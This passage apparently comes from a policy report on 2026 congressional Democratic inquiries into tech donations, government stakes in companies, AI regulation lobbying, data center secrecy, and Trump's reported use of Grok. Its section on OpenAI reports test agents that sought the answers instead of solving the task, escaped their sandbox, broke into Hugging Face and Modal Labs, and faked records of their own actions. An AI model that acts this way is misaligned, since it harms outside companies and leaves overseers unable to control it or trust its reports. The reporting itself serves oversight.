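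*Nvidia and Apple each gave $25M to Trump's ballroom, Washington Post says* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a spreadsheet lists 67 donations of at least $10,000 received by the end of September, but Reuters and Axios describe the money as committed. A donor that has only pledged money can still withhold it if a decision goes against it.

Apple and Nvidia gave $25 million each, the largest amount on the list. Google gave $22 million through its 2025 settlement of Trump's lawsuit against YouTube. Together the three companies account for more than a fifth of the total. Technology companies' share may be larger, since donors who asked to remain anonymous gave another $77 million. The White House had named 37 donors in October 2025, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Palantir (the data company run by Alex Karp), but it left out Nvidia and did not say how much each donor gave.

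Apple wanted relief from tariffs on the products it makes in Asia. The administration exempted smartphones in April 2025, three months before Trump announced the ballroom, so the gift is unlikely to have led to that decision. Apple could have given to protect the exemption or to win others, but no public evidence shows that it did. The company declined to comment. Nvidia wanted to sell advanced chips to China, and Trump agreed to allow some sales in December 2025. Nvidia told Reuters that it was proud to give to a nonpartisan trust and that its support for the country was "independent of any business interests". Google secured an end to the lawsuit, which was Trump's private claim and not a government case.

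The Post also found that about half of the money came from companies with federal contracts during Trump's second term, or from their executives. This is limited evidence of a conflict of interest, because most of the largest American companies sell something to the government. The Post also reported that some previously unnamed donors later benefited from contracts or regulatory decisions. That finding is more useful to investigators, who can compare the dates of the donations with the dates of the government's actions. A White House spokesman called the alleged conflicts of interest "fake" and said the same critics would complain if taxpayers were paying.

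### Equity and warrant deals

The administration has bought shares in private companies or taken warrants, which let it buy shares later at a fixed price. Basu puts the total at roughly $30 billion across more than 40 companies and links to *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40* (DeHaven, 2026), which counted exactly 40. That count includes unsigned deals. Ehsan (2026) explains in *Trump’s Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies* that four letters of intent on October 22, for awards worth $389 million, brought it to 40.

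Counts of the government's ownership deals vary with what they include. Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* includes pending deals and unused warrants, but not deals by the Development Finance Corporation, a government lender that Congress authorized in 2018 to buy shares. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, includes that lender's deals and had counted 43 deals in all by late October.

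The dollar figure is harder to check because the government publishes no complete list of the deals. CFR's *Washington's Growing Portfolio* gives $26.5 billion across 29 deals. In July, Roytburg's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) gave $26.7 billion across 30 deals. A total near $30 billion by October is plausible.

Intel accounts for about a third of the money. In early August 2025, Trump demanded the resignation of its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, as *How President Trump Went From Demanding Intel's CEO Resign To Owning 10%* (2026) recounts. Later that month, Intel agreed to give the government 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion. The $8.9 billion came from existing federal chip programs, so Intel was largely giving up shares for funds it already expected to receive. This looks more like pressure on Intel than a favor to it, although the government did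 drop the profit-sharing terms on an earlier $2.2 billion grant and its right to reclaim the grant.

Ehsan calculated that the shares were worth about $40.6 billion by October 27, 2026. Roytburg also found that accounts in Trump's own name began buying Intel stock in March 2026. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says his children manage his assets in a trust.

The administration says the deals promote national competitiveness. CFR's *How the Government Invests* describes their aims as protecting supply chains and strengthening American technology, and notes that China's limits on rare earth exports in 2025 made these aims more urgent. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, compared the government's stakes in companies to a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund. Democrats are asking why the government chose one company over another, which these reasons don't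 explain.

That question applies most strongly to Vulcan Elements, a startup that makes rare earth magnets. Its investors include 1789 Capital, a venture fund where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. In November 2025, Vulcan received a $620 million Pentagon loan and the Commerce Department bought $50 million of its shares, according to the Washington Examiner's *Unusual government interventions into the private sector under Trump*. Faturechi (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Demand Answers After the White House Initiated a $620M Loan* that Peter Navarro, a White House aide, initiated the loan and the Pentagon then rushed to approve it. This is better evidence than timing alone because it identifies who intervened, but Navarro's reason remains unknown. Trump Jr. has repeatedly denied using his access to the government for profit.

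### Access to decisions on AI and chips

Basu expects Zuckerberg to face scrutiny for pressing Trump to back off AI safety regulation. Earlier reports describe that pressure in somewhat milder terms. In August 2026 the White House was considering a national AI regulator modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers. According to Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, industry would have run either of the two versions under discussion.

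Zuckerberg objected to Trump's plan for an AI regulator in a phone call with him in the week of August 17. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), citing Business Insider and its White House source, reported that Trump placed the call. Zuckerberg reportedly did not ask him to abandon the regulator, but argued that its members should share Trump's light-touch approach. Constantin, however, wrote that Zuckerberg called Trump. A phone log could show who placed the call, which matters a little because answering a president's question is different from seeking him out.

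The plan still existed on September 4. By September 17 it had disappeared, after Zuckerberg, Musk and Nvidia's Huang each called the White House separately, according to Duprey (2026) in *Gang of 3*. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *Musk ve Zuckerberg yapay zeka düzenleme planlarını geciktirmek için Trump ile görüştü* relays a Wall Street Journal report that all three had told Trump they were concerned about new restrictions.

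On September 29 the three men were photographed with Trump outside the West Wing after a meeting on AI (MPR News, *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests*, 2026). The meeting produced an industry pledge. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to Zuckerberg, citing one unnamed source. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that he also drafted the text. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign the pledge.

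If the reports are right, executives probably influenced the outcome. The reports contain no evidence that Trump listened to them because of their donations. Presidents regularly consult the industries they might regulate, and Trump had argued since the start of his term that heavy regulation would make the United States lose its lead in AI.

The history of chip exports shows why timing alone is weak evidence that an executive's access to Trump changed policy. On April 9, 2025, news outlets reported that the administration had shelved limits on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China after Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, that reportedly cost $1 million a head. That same day, the government told Nvidia it would need a license to sell the chip there. The administration relented in July, after Huang had met Trump again.

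### Records that could show an exchange

Swenson (2026), in *House Democrat expands investigation into Donald Trump Jr.'s investment firm*, describes a request that Democrats could adapt for technology companies. On November 23 Raskin wrote to four companies that had received investment from 1789 Capital before benefiting from federal contracts or policies. He asked each for two years of communications with the fund, along with other selected documents, to learn whether Trump Jr. had used inside information. So far he has only requested this material by letter. The fund's lawyers deny wrongdoing and say its investment strategy predates the administration.

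For a technology donor, the equivalent would be messages with Trump's fundraisers and aides, and the company's internal emails about its decision to give.

| Dealing | Public evidence of a link to a decision | Records that could show one |
|---|---|---|
| Inaugural and MAGA Inc. gifts | None beyond timing | Fundraisers' requests; emails on why and when to give |
| Musk's campaign money | Trump's 2025 threat to end his contracts | Musk's messages with Trump and aides before each gift |
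| Musk's government role | DOGE cuts at agencies overseeing his companies | Recusal notices; instructions to those agencies; messages to his companies' staff |
| Ballroom gifts | None beyond timing for Apple and Nvidia | Pledge agreements; payment dates; board papers |
| Equity deals | Navarro's request on Vulcan's behalf | Memos comparing applicants; messages between Vulcan, its investors and officials |
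| AI regulator | Reported calls before the plan disappeared | Call notes; drafts of the pledge |

A lobbyist's memo that listed a gift beside a pending tariff or export decision would be strong evidence of what the company hoped for. To show an exchange, a committee would also need evidence that officials understood the terms, such as a message in which an aide mentioned the money and the decision together. Company records could also clear a company. For example, a budget drawn up before the 2024 election that set aside $1 million for the inauguration of whichever candidate won would support the claim that such gifts are customary better than any later statement.

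## Demands for data center records, July to December 2026

Between July and December 2026, two House Democrats asked six companies for records about data centers. Frank Pallone asked Elon Musk's SpaceXAI about power, pollution and water at its sites near Memphis. Jamie Raskin asked all six companies about nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), which bar the people who sign them, often local officials, from discussing a project. Both men wrote as ranking minority members, so neither could compel an answer.

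### Pallone's letter about Colossus

SpaceXAI is the AI arm of SpaceX, which bought xAI earlier in 2026. It has trained its chatbot, Grok, at its two data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. The grid could not supply enough electricity as soon as the company wanted it, so the company trucked in natural gas turbines. The turbines for Colossus 2 are just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

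In a July 28 letter to Musk, Pallone (2026) alleged that Colossus 1 had at least 16 turbines by June 2024 and eventually 35. The company applied in January 2025 for a permit for only 15, which the county health department approved that July. The department had earlier called the turbines exempt without explaining which exemption applied. Pallone dates the increase to 35 between June 2025 and March 2026, but this is probably a year too late, because one of the articles he cites appeared in April 2025. Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* also reports that environmental lawyers counted 35 from the air about four months after the company applied.

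The Southaven fleet grew faster. Pallone took most of his figures from court filings, while Scientific American gives counts by the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality.

| Date | Pallone's figures | State regulators' count |
|---|---|---|
| August 18, 2025 | 13 due by early September, 16 planned | Not given |
| August 29, 2025 | 18 | Not given |
| Early January 2026 | At least 27 | Not given |
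| May 2026 | 57 | 46 |
| June 2026 | At least 60 | 60 |
| July 2026 | Not given | 69 |

The two sets of figures for May differ by 11 turbines. Pallone asked for a dated list of every turbine, which would resolve the difference. By July the turbines could generate about 1,775 megawatts, enough to power more than 1.4 million homes.

Pallone wrote that the Southaven turbines could emit about 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and more than 40 tons of formaldehyde a year. Those figures are potential emissions, not measurements. One resident's air monitors recorded fine particles above the federal daily standard about a third of the time over four months. The monitors could not determine how much came from the plant, but the company's own emissions data might show this.

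### The permits in dispute

SpaceXAI argues that its turbines are mobile because they sit on trailers. Mississippi's regulators accepted that portable equipment could run for up to a year without an air permit. Pallone replied that the Clean Air Act's mobile category mainly covers vehicles and the engines that move equipment, and that putting a power plant on wheels does not exempt it. His best evidence is a January 2026 rule in which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote that it had treated even portable combustion turbines as stationary sources. The EPA issued that rule under Trump, so the company cannot easily dismiss the argument as partisan.

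The NAACP made a similar argument in its February *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026) and sued in April. On June 15 the Justice Department asked to join the case on the company's side and have it dismissed, arguing that cutting off the power would threaten AI innovation and national security. A Pentagon official swore that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work.

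On July 30, two days after Pallone's letter, a Mississippi commission and a SpaceX subsidiary agreed on what the company called "a fixed removal timeline for all 69" temporary gas turbines, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Removing Gas Turbines from Mississippi Data Center* (2026). But the agreement let 13 turbines run past their one-year limit until the end of 2026, and 42 others can stay into 2027. The first turbines were about to reach that limit, which explains the timing better than Pallone's letter does. The company also has a permit for a permanent plant of 41 turbines in Southaven, which environmental groups are challenging.

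Congress can pursue the permit question however the courts decide it, whether in the October 30 federal ruling on the Southaven turbines or on appeal. If the law exempts a trailer-mounted power plant for a year, Congress can change the law. Otherwise, a committee can ask why regulators in two states let the turbines run.

### What Pallone asked for

Pallone made ten requests and set a deadline of August 11. He asked for details of every turbine used since January 2024 or planned through 2028, including its permits and pollution controls. He also asked for internal documents on whether the company needed permits, and for its analyses of emissions, power and water use, and water contamination.

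He also requested all communications about the two sites with ten public bodies:

- the Shelby County Health Department, the city of Memphis and the state of Tennessee;
- Mississippi's environmental regulator and the state of Mississippi;
- the Justice Department, the EPA, the Energy Department, the Commerce Department and the White House.

SpaceXAI's messages with the federal government are the most likely to help establish whether Musk received favors. They could show whether the company asked the Justice Department to intervene or the department offered. But the Pentagon's use of Grok may fully explain the intervention, and Musk gave most of his midterm money after it. A committee could seek the company's copies of the messages without asking the department for its internal deliberations, though the administration might still object to the messages' release.

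Pallone's last request concerned a wastewater recycling plant that the company had promised Memphis. In early June, company representatives told his staff that a pause announced in April would delay the work by four months. Two weeks later, the mayor said construction might not resume until March 2027. The representatives may have misled the staff, or the plan may have changed. The head of the city's utility said the company had restructured and brought in a new engineering team, which supports the second explanation. Memphis never obtained a binding agreement, so it had little power to hold the company to its promise.

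Pallone called SpaceXAI "by far" the worst prepared of the companies his staff had met. According to *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (Siegel, 2026), the others included Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Oracle and Amazon, and Pallone said most had provided useful information. He denied choosing Musk for political reasons. SpaceXAI does not appear to have replied to him publicly, although it has defended its turbines in court.

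### How a data center NDA works

A developer often approaches a city or county before it has bought land, sometimes through a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name. It asks officials to sign a nondisclosure agreement, then tells them how much land, electricity and water it needs. The officials can negotiate over roads, pipes and tax breaks, but they can't tell residents who wants to build or what the project would use. The company decides when to announce the project. Noël argues in *The Secret Data Center Buildout*, published by the advocacy group Public Citizen, that by then developers have often secured their permits and subsidies, and residents can influence little.

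William Jerome, a Southaven alderman, told Scientific American that he signed his first NDA a few days before SpaceXAI's project became public. It barred him from discussing the project until the company announced it. He said the city had nothing to hide and the company had done nothing illegal, but he would advise other cities to check their zoning and keep data centers far from homes. Other officials may have known about the project for much longer, and the dates on their agreements would show how long.

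Some NDAs cover far more. Novaknown's *Amazon Drops Government NDAs After Keeping County Data-Center Talks Secret* (2026) describes one that Amazon's cloud business signed with Pima County, Arizona, in March 2023. The county could not even reveal that the two were talking without Amazon's written consent. The agreement allowed disclosures required by public records law, but residents are unlikely to request records of a negotiation they don't know about.

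Records requests may yield little, because states commonly exempt trade secrets and some exempt unfinished development deals. WSB-TV's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google pledge more transparency on data center* (2026) found page after page of redactions in Google's agreement with a water authority in Georgia. In Virginia, 25 of the 31 localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center had a nondisclosure agreement, according to research cited in the AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Economic Development*.

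Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to want secrecy. Landowners can raise their prices when they learn that a very rich company needs their land. Competitors could estimate a company's future computing capacity from its power request, or try to take the same site and grid connection. Detailed plans of cables and backup generators could help a saboteur. Companies also consider many sites where they never build, and publicity could start local fights over them. Officials may accept secrecy terms because they fear losing the project to the next county.

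These reasons for secrecy don't apply equally to every record. The argument about land prices no longer applies once the company controls the site, and a yearly water total reveals little that would help a saboteur find a cable to cut. The concern about competition lasts longer, since a forecast of power use can interest rivals long after construction begins. A committee could reasonably agree to keep the forecast for a single building private while publishing the building's effect on the local grid.

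### Raskin's September letters

Raskin wrote to Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle on September 29, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Jamie Raskin Probes Secret AI Data Center Deals* (2026). He announced the letters the next day. Microsoft, which had promised in March to stop using such agreements, did not receive a letter.

Raskin asked for the companies' NDAs with officials and the projected electricity and water use of their data centers. He also asked about public subsidies, special exemptions from tax, environmental and zoning laws, and whether the companies had used NDAs to block public records requests (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Raskin Probes Big Tech’s Use of Non-Disclosure Agreements*, 2026). A contract does not normally override a state's records law, so an official who withheld a document only because of an NDA may have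 broken that law.

Amazon announced on October 2 that it no longer used NDAs with government agencies on its projects. It also promised to spend more than $1 billion over five years on the communities where it builds and to publish its energy and water use each year. *Amazon Is Making Concessions to Data Center Critics* (Gil, 2026) noted that, along with the concessions, Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, warned that continued opposition could have major consequences for the country. By mid-November, Google had joined Amazon and Microsoft in pledging to end or phase out the agreements, according to Focal News' *Amazon, Microsoft, Google to end NDAs with local governments on data centers* (2026).

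*Jamie Raskin Is Scoring Big Wins For The American People* (Jones and Easley, 2026), a partisan newsletter article, credits the investigation with persuading Amazon, Google and Oracle to drop NDAs. The letters may have helped, but Amazon is unlikely to have put together a billion-dollar program in three days. WSB-TV linked the pledges to its own reporting on secret agreements in Georgia. *Big Tech's Secret AI Data Center Deals Have Become a Political Liability* (The Business Index, October 1, 2026) reported that the companies also faced a bipartisan House bill and a ban in Pennsylvania.

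Amazon's promise leaves much of the earlier secrecy in place. The company has not said whether it has released agencies from existing agreements, and the Pima County contract appears to run until March 2028. The promise also covers only government agencies, and many electric utilities are private companies. An NDA with one of them could still hide how much power a data center will use and who will pay for new lines. Inside the Suits' *Amazon's data centre commitment* (2026) notes that a single county NDA dated after October 2 would show that Amazon had broken the promise.

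Meta is missing from all these lists of companies giving up NDAs, although Noël names it among the companies that use NDAs. It is also reportedly an early target for subpoenas. If Meta has not answered Raskin by the time he can issue subpoenas, its agreements with officials would be an easy first demand, because the documents are few and easy to identify, and both sides already have them.

### The letters to Musk and QTS

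Raskin wrote to Musk on Monday, December 7, and also asked the data center builder QTS for answers, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary *Raskin Digs Into Musk On Data Center Nondisclosure Agreements* (2026). He addressed the QTS letter to the two chief executives of the company, which is owned by the investment firm Blackstone. Neither company has had time to give a considered reply.

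The letter to Musk concerns NDAs about the Memphis and Southaven projects. *After Pushing Other Tech Giants to Drop Data Center NDAs* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports Raskin's claim that the NDAs kept residents from learning about energy use, pollution and other effects. SEJ's summary describes a practice of "forcing" state and local officials to sign. Jerome's published account doesn't mention coercion, though an official who refuses to sign might be left out of the talks. Drafts and emails could show what SpaceXAI told officials about the consequences of refusing.

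QTS builds data centers that other companies use, so its NDAs may conceal its customers' names. A technology company could keep its promise not to sign NDAs with a county while its landlord signed one. QTS's leases and messages with tenants would show whether that happens.

### Records that public filings and lawsuits leave out

Utilities must ask state commissions to approve many contracts and rates, and those filings could show what data centers cost other customers. But companies can often file the important parts confidentially. According to an October 2025 letter released by the office of Kevin Mullin (2025), a California Democrat, crucial information about data centers was missing from the public versions of such filings.

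Senators have met the same obstacle. In December 2025, Elizabeth Warren and two colleagues wrote to seven companies about rising electricity bills and "opaque agreements" with utilities (Office of Elizabeth Warren, *Senator Warren, Lawmakers Open Investigation into Big Tech Data Centers’ Role*, 2025). In March 2026, Blumenthal (2026), the ranking member of a Senate investigations subcommittee, asked state utility commissions to provide NDAs and other restrictions on disclosure. A Senate committee could therefore subpoena many of the same records if the House inquiry stalled.

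Lawsuits have produced better evidence about Southaven than any public filing. The NAACP's case brought out emails in which a consultant told regulators that the company planned 16 turbines, and a company declaration showing how the number grew. But parties to a lawsuit can demand only documents relevant to their claims, a judge can seal what they obtain, and they can demand nothing more once the case is settled or dismissed. A clean air case is also unlikely to reveal what SpaceXAI said to the White House or what it has negotiated in other states.

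| Subject | Already public in part | What a subpoena could add | Possible law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbines | Court exhibits, permits, regulators' counts | Permit advice, emissions data, plans through 2028 | Permit rules for portable power plants |
| Contacts with officials | Some emails from lawsuits | The company's messages with federal agencies and the White House | Rules on permits and enforcement |
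| Electricity | Redacted utility filings | Full contracts, demand forecasts, cost estimates | Rules on who pays for grid upgrades |
| Water | Company promises, some local contracts | Projected use, contamination studies, reasons for delays | Siting and water standards |
| NDAs | Agreements that local governments have released | A national list, with dates and blocked records requests | A ban or time limit on NDAs |

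A committee would not have to accept a company's redactions, whereas a resident usually must unless a court orders fuller disclosure. It could use the full contracts to calculate how much of a new power line ordinary customers are paying for, and publish the result without the commercial terms. But some of the most useful numbers may not exist, because a company may never have estimated, for example, the pollution from its temporary turbines.

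### The laws Democrats propose

Pallone's requests closely fit his committee's work. He wants federal pollution rules for data centers, standards for where companies may build them, and protection for electricity customers. Turbine inventories, power contracts and water studies would help lawmakers draft such laws, so the demands have a clear legislative purpose.

In June 2026 Pallone endorsed a national pause on data center construction. By late July he called it a fallback in case Congress could not agree on other limits. He wrote in his letter to Musk that "we may need a moratorium" if Congress fails to act. Siegel reported that other senior Democrats had not joined Pallone. Kathy Castor of Florida opposed a moratorium, Hakeem Jeffries said he had not taken that position, and Chuck Schumer said Senate Democrats had not told companies to stop building.

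The Energy and Commerce Committee unanimously approved a more modest bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act, in July. It would require states to consider, but not to adopt, a standard under which data centers pay the full cost of the electricity infrastructure they need. Inside the Suits reported that the Senate blocked a bill on grid connection costs at the end of September. Unredacted contracts could help Democrats argue for a stronger law, or help companies show that they already pay their share.

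Raskin's inquiry has a less obvious connection to his committee, which does not handle electricity or water. A court can refuse to enforce a subpoena that goes beyond a committee's assigned subjects. Raskin could argue that secret deals restrict competition or stop elected officials from speaking to voters. He could also leave the subpoena to House Oversight, which has broader jurisdiction.

The AI Now Institute proposes that Congress ban developers from signing NDAs with state and local governments on large projects. Aiming the ban at developers makes sense because Congress has broad power to regulate companies, but under Supreme Court precedent it cannot order states to carry out federal policy. Reading the NDAs would help lawmakers choose between a complete ban and a narrower rule, such as one that ends secrecy before the first public vote.

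None of these bills would pass easily. Most would need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature, and a moratorium looks almost impossible while he is president. Regulating the portable turbines would take a smaller change. If SpaceXAI's records show that it put a power plant on trailers mainly to avoid a permit, Congress could close that loophole with a short amendment to the Clean Air Act and leave the rest of the industry free to build.

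## Demands for records on AI systems, August to November 2026

In August 2026, 29 House Democrats asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, how AI agents it was testing (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) had broken into another company's systems. OpenAI answered some of the questions but withheld its most detailed records. In October, Raskin and Garcia asked Trump to preserve his conversations with Musk's chatbot, Grok, after a report that he had asked it about capturing Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president. A White House official said only that the administration keeps the records the law requires.

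### The incident at OpenAI

On July 16, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder it suspected was an AI agent had entered its systems. On July 21, OpenAI acknowledged that the agent was its own. OpenAI had been giving its models a cybersecurity test, with some of their safeguards lowered, on a system that was supposed to have no internet access.

The August 10 letter, published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), says the models looked for the test's answers instead of solving it. They used an unknown software flaw to get online, then attacked Hugging Face because it might have held the answers. They were loose for more than four days and also broke into a second company, Modal Labs. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had already called for a hearing in late July, according to Common Dreams' *Casar Demands Hearing After OpenAI Model Goes 'Full Cybercriminal'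 on Another Firm*.

Casar wrote the August letter with Doris Matsui of California. They also cited a British government institute, which had reported that agents running on an OpenAI model took two unauthorized actions during the institute's tests. The members wanted to know whether the Hugging Face incident was an isolated accident or part of a pattern.

### The 23 questions and OpenAI's answer

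The letter asked OpenAI to publish the logs of the agents' actions and to answer 23 questions by August 24. The table below groups most of the questions by subject. Its third column is based on Casar's September 2 reply to the company.

| Subject | Records that could answer | Still missing on September 2 | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline and detection | Logs, security alerts, staff messages | The logs | Software flaws and other companies' data in the logs |
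| Risk ratings and safeguards | Safety test results, internal approvals | The rating, its date and who made it | Trade secrets |
| Why the agents attacked | Test instructions, scoring rules, the models' written reasoning | Instructions and scoring rules | Trade secrets, and the risk of spoiling future tests |
| Monitoring | Staff reports of disconnected monitoring | Any account of the reported cases | Unmonitored tests may have left few records |
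| Other incidents | Incident reports | A count for the past year | OpenAI may never have made one |
| Warnings to authorities | Messages with agencies and the White House | The name of any agency OpenAI told | Officials may object to release |

OpenAI replied on August 31, a week late. Casar (2026) wrote that the company had pointed him to a conference presentation, its own report, and investigations by METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks. OpenAI also described work on shutting down misbehaving systems automatically. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) explains that alerts currently go to staff, who pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

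Casar called the response insufficient, although the published reports had disclosed that about 1,200 agents coordinated through a message board they improvised on OpenAI's systems, and that some 700 joined the attack. The agents had first reached the internet without permission on May 26. OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, but the tests continued both times. Staff messages from those two dates would show who knew about the alerts and why nobody stopped the tests. They may be more useful to a committee than the agents' logs, because the remaining dispute is largely about people's decisions.

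OpenAI responded to the demand for logs mainly by saying that outsiders had already investigated. Casar replied that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was not public release. He said they could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13, which left out the agents' message boards in May. Citing The New York Times, a September 9 letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) alleged that OpenAI had dictated the audit's terms and allowed data on a single week. The two accounts of the period differ, but OpenAI's agreement with the investigators should show which is right, and it would be short and easy to subpoena.

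Casar's request was in one way more demanding than a subpoena, because he wanted the logs made public. OpenAI could reasonably object that publishing raw logs might teach attackers how to repeat the break-in, but that objection is much weaker against a committee, whose staff could read them in private. The logs may also be unreliable, because investigators found that agents had faked some records of their own actions and tried to alter transcripts. A committee would need to check the logs against network records or other data the agents could not change.

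Some of the questions do not suit a document subpoena. The members asked OpenAI how many times in a year its models had acted outside their authorized limits. If the company never counted, a committee would have to demand the incident reports and count the incidents itself. The members also asked whether OpenAI would guarantee that nothing similar would happen again, which a witness would have to answer.

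The demand has a clear legislative purpose. The AI Kill Switch Act, a pending bill, would let the secretary of homeland security require a company to turn off a model after certain incidents. Lawmakers drafting such a rule would need to know how quickly OpenAI noticed this incident and whether it could have stopped the agents sooner.

### Anthropic and the Republican inquiries

Casar's letter to OpenAI doesn't mention the Brockmans' gift to MAGA Inc. or any other donation. Casar also led a similar demand to Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, about three incidents in which its models had hacked other organizations. Anthropic replied on August 24 and also withheld its logs. Casar (2026) told its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company had not fully answered most of the questions. Casar's office singled out Anthropic's failure to say how often its models had acted outside their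 limits in the past year and whom it had told (*Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). He gave both companies until September 15 to answer in full, but this deadline, like the first, was not binding.

Some Republicans have asked OpenAI similar questions. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri opened his own investigation and gave the company until October 1 to answer 16 questions and hand over records. He called it reckless to keep testing after signs of trouble, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. A Republican and a Democrat on a House homeland security subcommittee also requested a briefing, as House Homeland Security Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* shows. Republican interest would matter if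 OpenAI defied a Senate subpoena, because Democrats would need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. They would probably get those votes more easily for a case about rogue AI agents than for one about Trump's donors.

### Why testimony depended on Mike Johnson

Also on August 10, a group of 19 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, in a letter to arrange open hearings immediately. They wanted the heads of the largest AI companies to "answer questions under oath" and independent experts to testify about the dangers (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). They also raised the threat of mass unemployment, which the questions to OpenAI did not cover.

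Democrats could not schedule a committee hearing or force anyone to attend one. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Johnson and the Republican committee chairs decided whether to hold hearings. A chair could have called one against Johnson's wishes but was unlikely to. Johnson had met Altman in June and described the meeting as very good and productive. He favored a light-touch framework for AI, while Altman had urged Congress to pay for testing instead of requiring approval for new models.

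Johnson will lose that control in January, but Casar is not expected to chair a committee with power over AI companies. He sits on House Oversight and leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus, a group of Democratic members that cannot issue subpoenas. Garcia, Raskin and Pallone signed neither the letter to OpenAI nor the one to Johnson. One of them, or another chair, would have to take up Casar's demand before Altman faced a House subpoena.

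Democrats have also not decided whether to give AI its own committee. Jeffries declined in October to rule out a select committee, a temporary panel with a special assignment. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were trying to block the idea to keep their own committees' authority over AI. Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both chambers before he lost the Senate leadership contest, and Schumer has not said where he stands. A single committee might spare companies overlapping demands, but it would need its own members, staff and subpoena authority before it could start.

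### Trump's reported use of Grok

TIME reported on October 1 that Trump and Musk had met in the Oval Office in December 2025 and that Trump had spent hours there asking Grok about his presidency and legacy. *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026) attributes this account to an official who was present. Trump reportedly asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured Maduro. Grok reportedly replied that Maduro was a deeply unpopular dictator and that many would probably celebrate his fall. US forces captured Maduro a few weeks later.

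The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) notes that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. The reported question was about public opinion, and Trump could have asked an adviser the same thing. Asking Grok whether to order the raid or how to carry it out would have been more serious, but there is no published report that he did.

In an October 28 letter to Trump (House Judiciary Democrats, 2026), Raskin and Garcia asked whether he had "actually been soliciting advice" from Grok for his official duties. They told him to preserve all prompts that he and his staff had submitted to chatbots for official work, along with the answers. They also wanted a closed-door briefing by November 11 (House Oversight Democrats, *Ranking Members Robert Garcia and Jamie Raskin Demand White House Preserve Trump’s*, 2026).

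The Washington Post then reported a broader plan in *Inside the investigative blitz coming for Trump's corporate allies* (Verma, 2026). Two unnamed people told the Post that the House was preparing to investigate Trump's use of Grok to plan the operation. They described a larger role for Grok than TIME's source did. Raskin and Garcia have publicly expressed interest in the chats, but the public letter does not announce an investigation of Grok's role in planning a raid. Musk and X, his social media company, did not immediately respond to the Post.

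The letter gives three reasons for concern. The first is that chatbots make mistakes. The lawmakers cited a military intelligence report whose author had relied on a chatbot that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo. They also cited reporting that partly blamed overreliance on AI for a US strike on an Iranian school that killed at least 123 children. Neither case establishes that Grok was involved. The second is that outsiders might gain access to sensitive conversations on a commercial system.

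Their third reason was that a chatbot's owner can change its answers. In July 2025, after Musk had Grok adjusted to make it less "politically correct", it praised Adolf Hitler. The letter offers no evidence that he shaped Grok's advice on Venezuela. To find out whether he did, a committee would need Grok's operating instructions and a history of changes to them before the December meeting. SpaceXAI would almost certainly call those trade secrets, but that gives it no right to withhold them from Congress.

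### Where the Grok records might be

Raskin and Garcia rely on the Presidential Records Act, a law passed after Watergate that makes records of a president's official work public property. A question to Grok about capturing a foreign leader seems to fit that definition easily, but questions about Trump's personal legacy might not.

The White House may not accept that the Act binds it. In April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that the Act is unconstitutional. *House Democrats Litigation Task Force Submits Amicus Brief Defending Watergate Era Law* describes the task force's support for historians who are challenging that conclusion in court. Schiff (2026) and other senators had also complained that new White House guidelines in effect let staff choose which messages on personal devices to keep. The official's assurance that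 the administration preserves everything the law requires therefore doesn't settle whether the Grok chats still exist.

SpaceXAI might have its own copies of the conversation. The law firm King & Spalding expects, in *Where Do We Go From Here?*, that Democrats will turn quickly to companies when the administration refuses to provide information, and a request for these copies would be an obvious example. But the October letter went to Trump and included no request for SpaceXAI to keep anything. Published reports also don't identify whose account or device he used. If the user deleted the conversation, the company may have nothing to produce.

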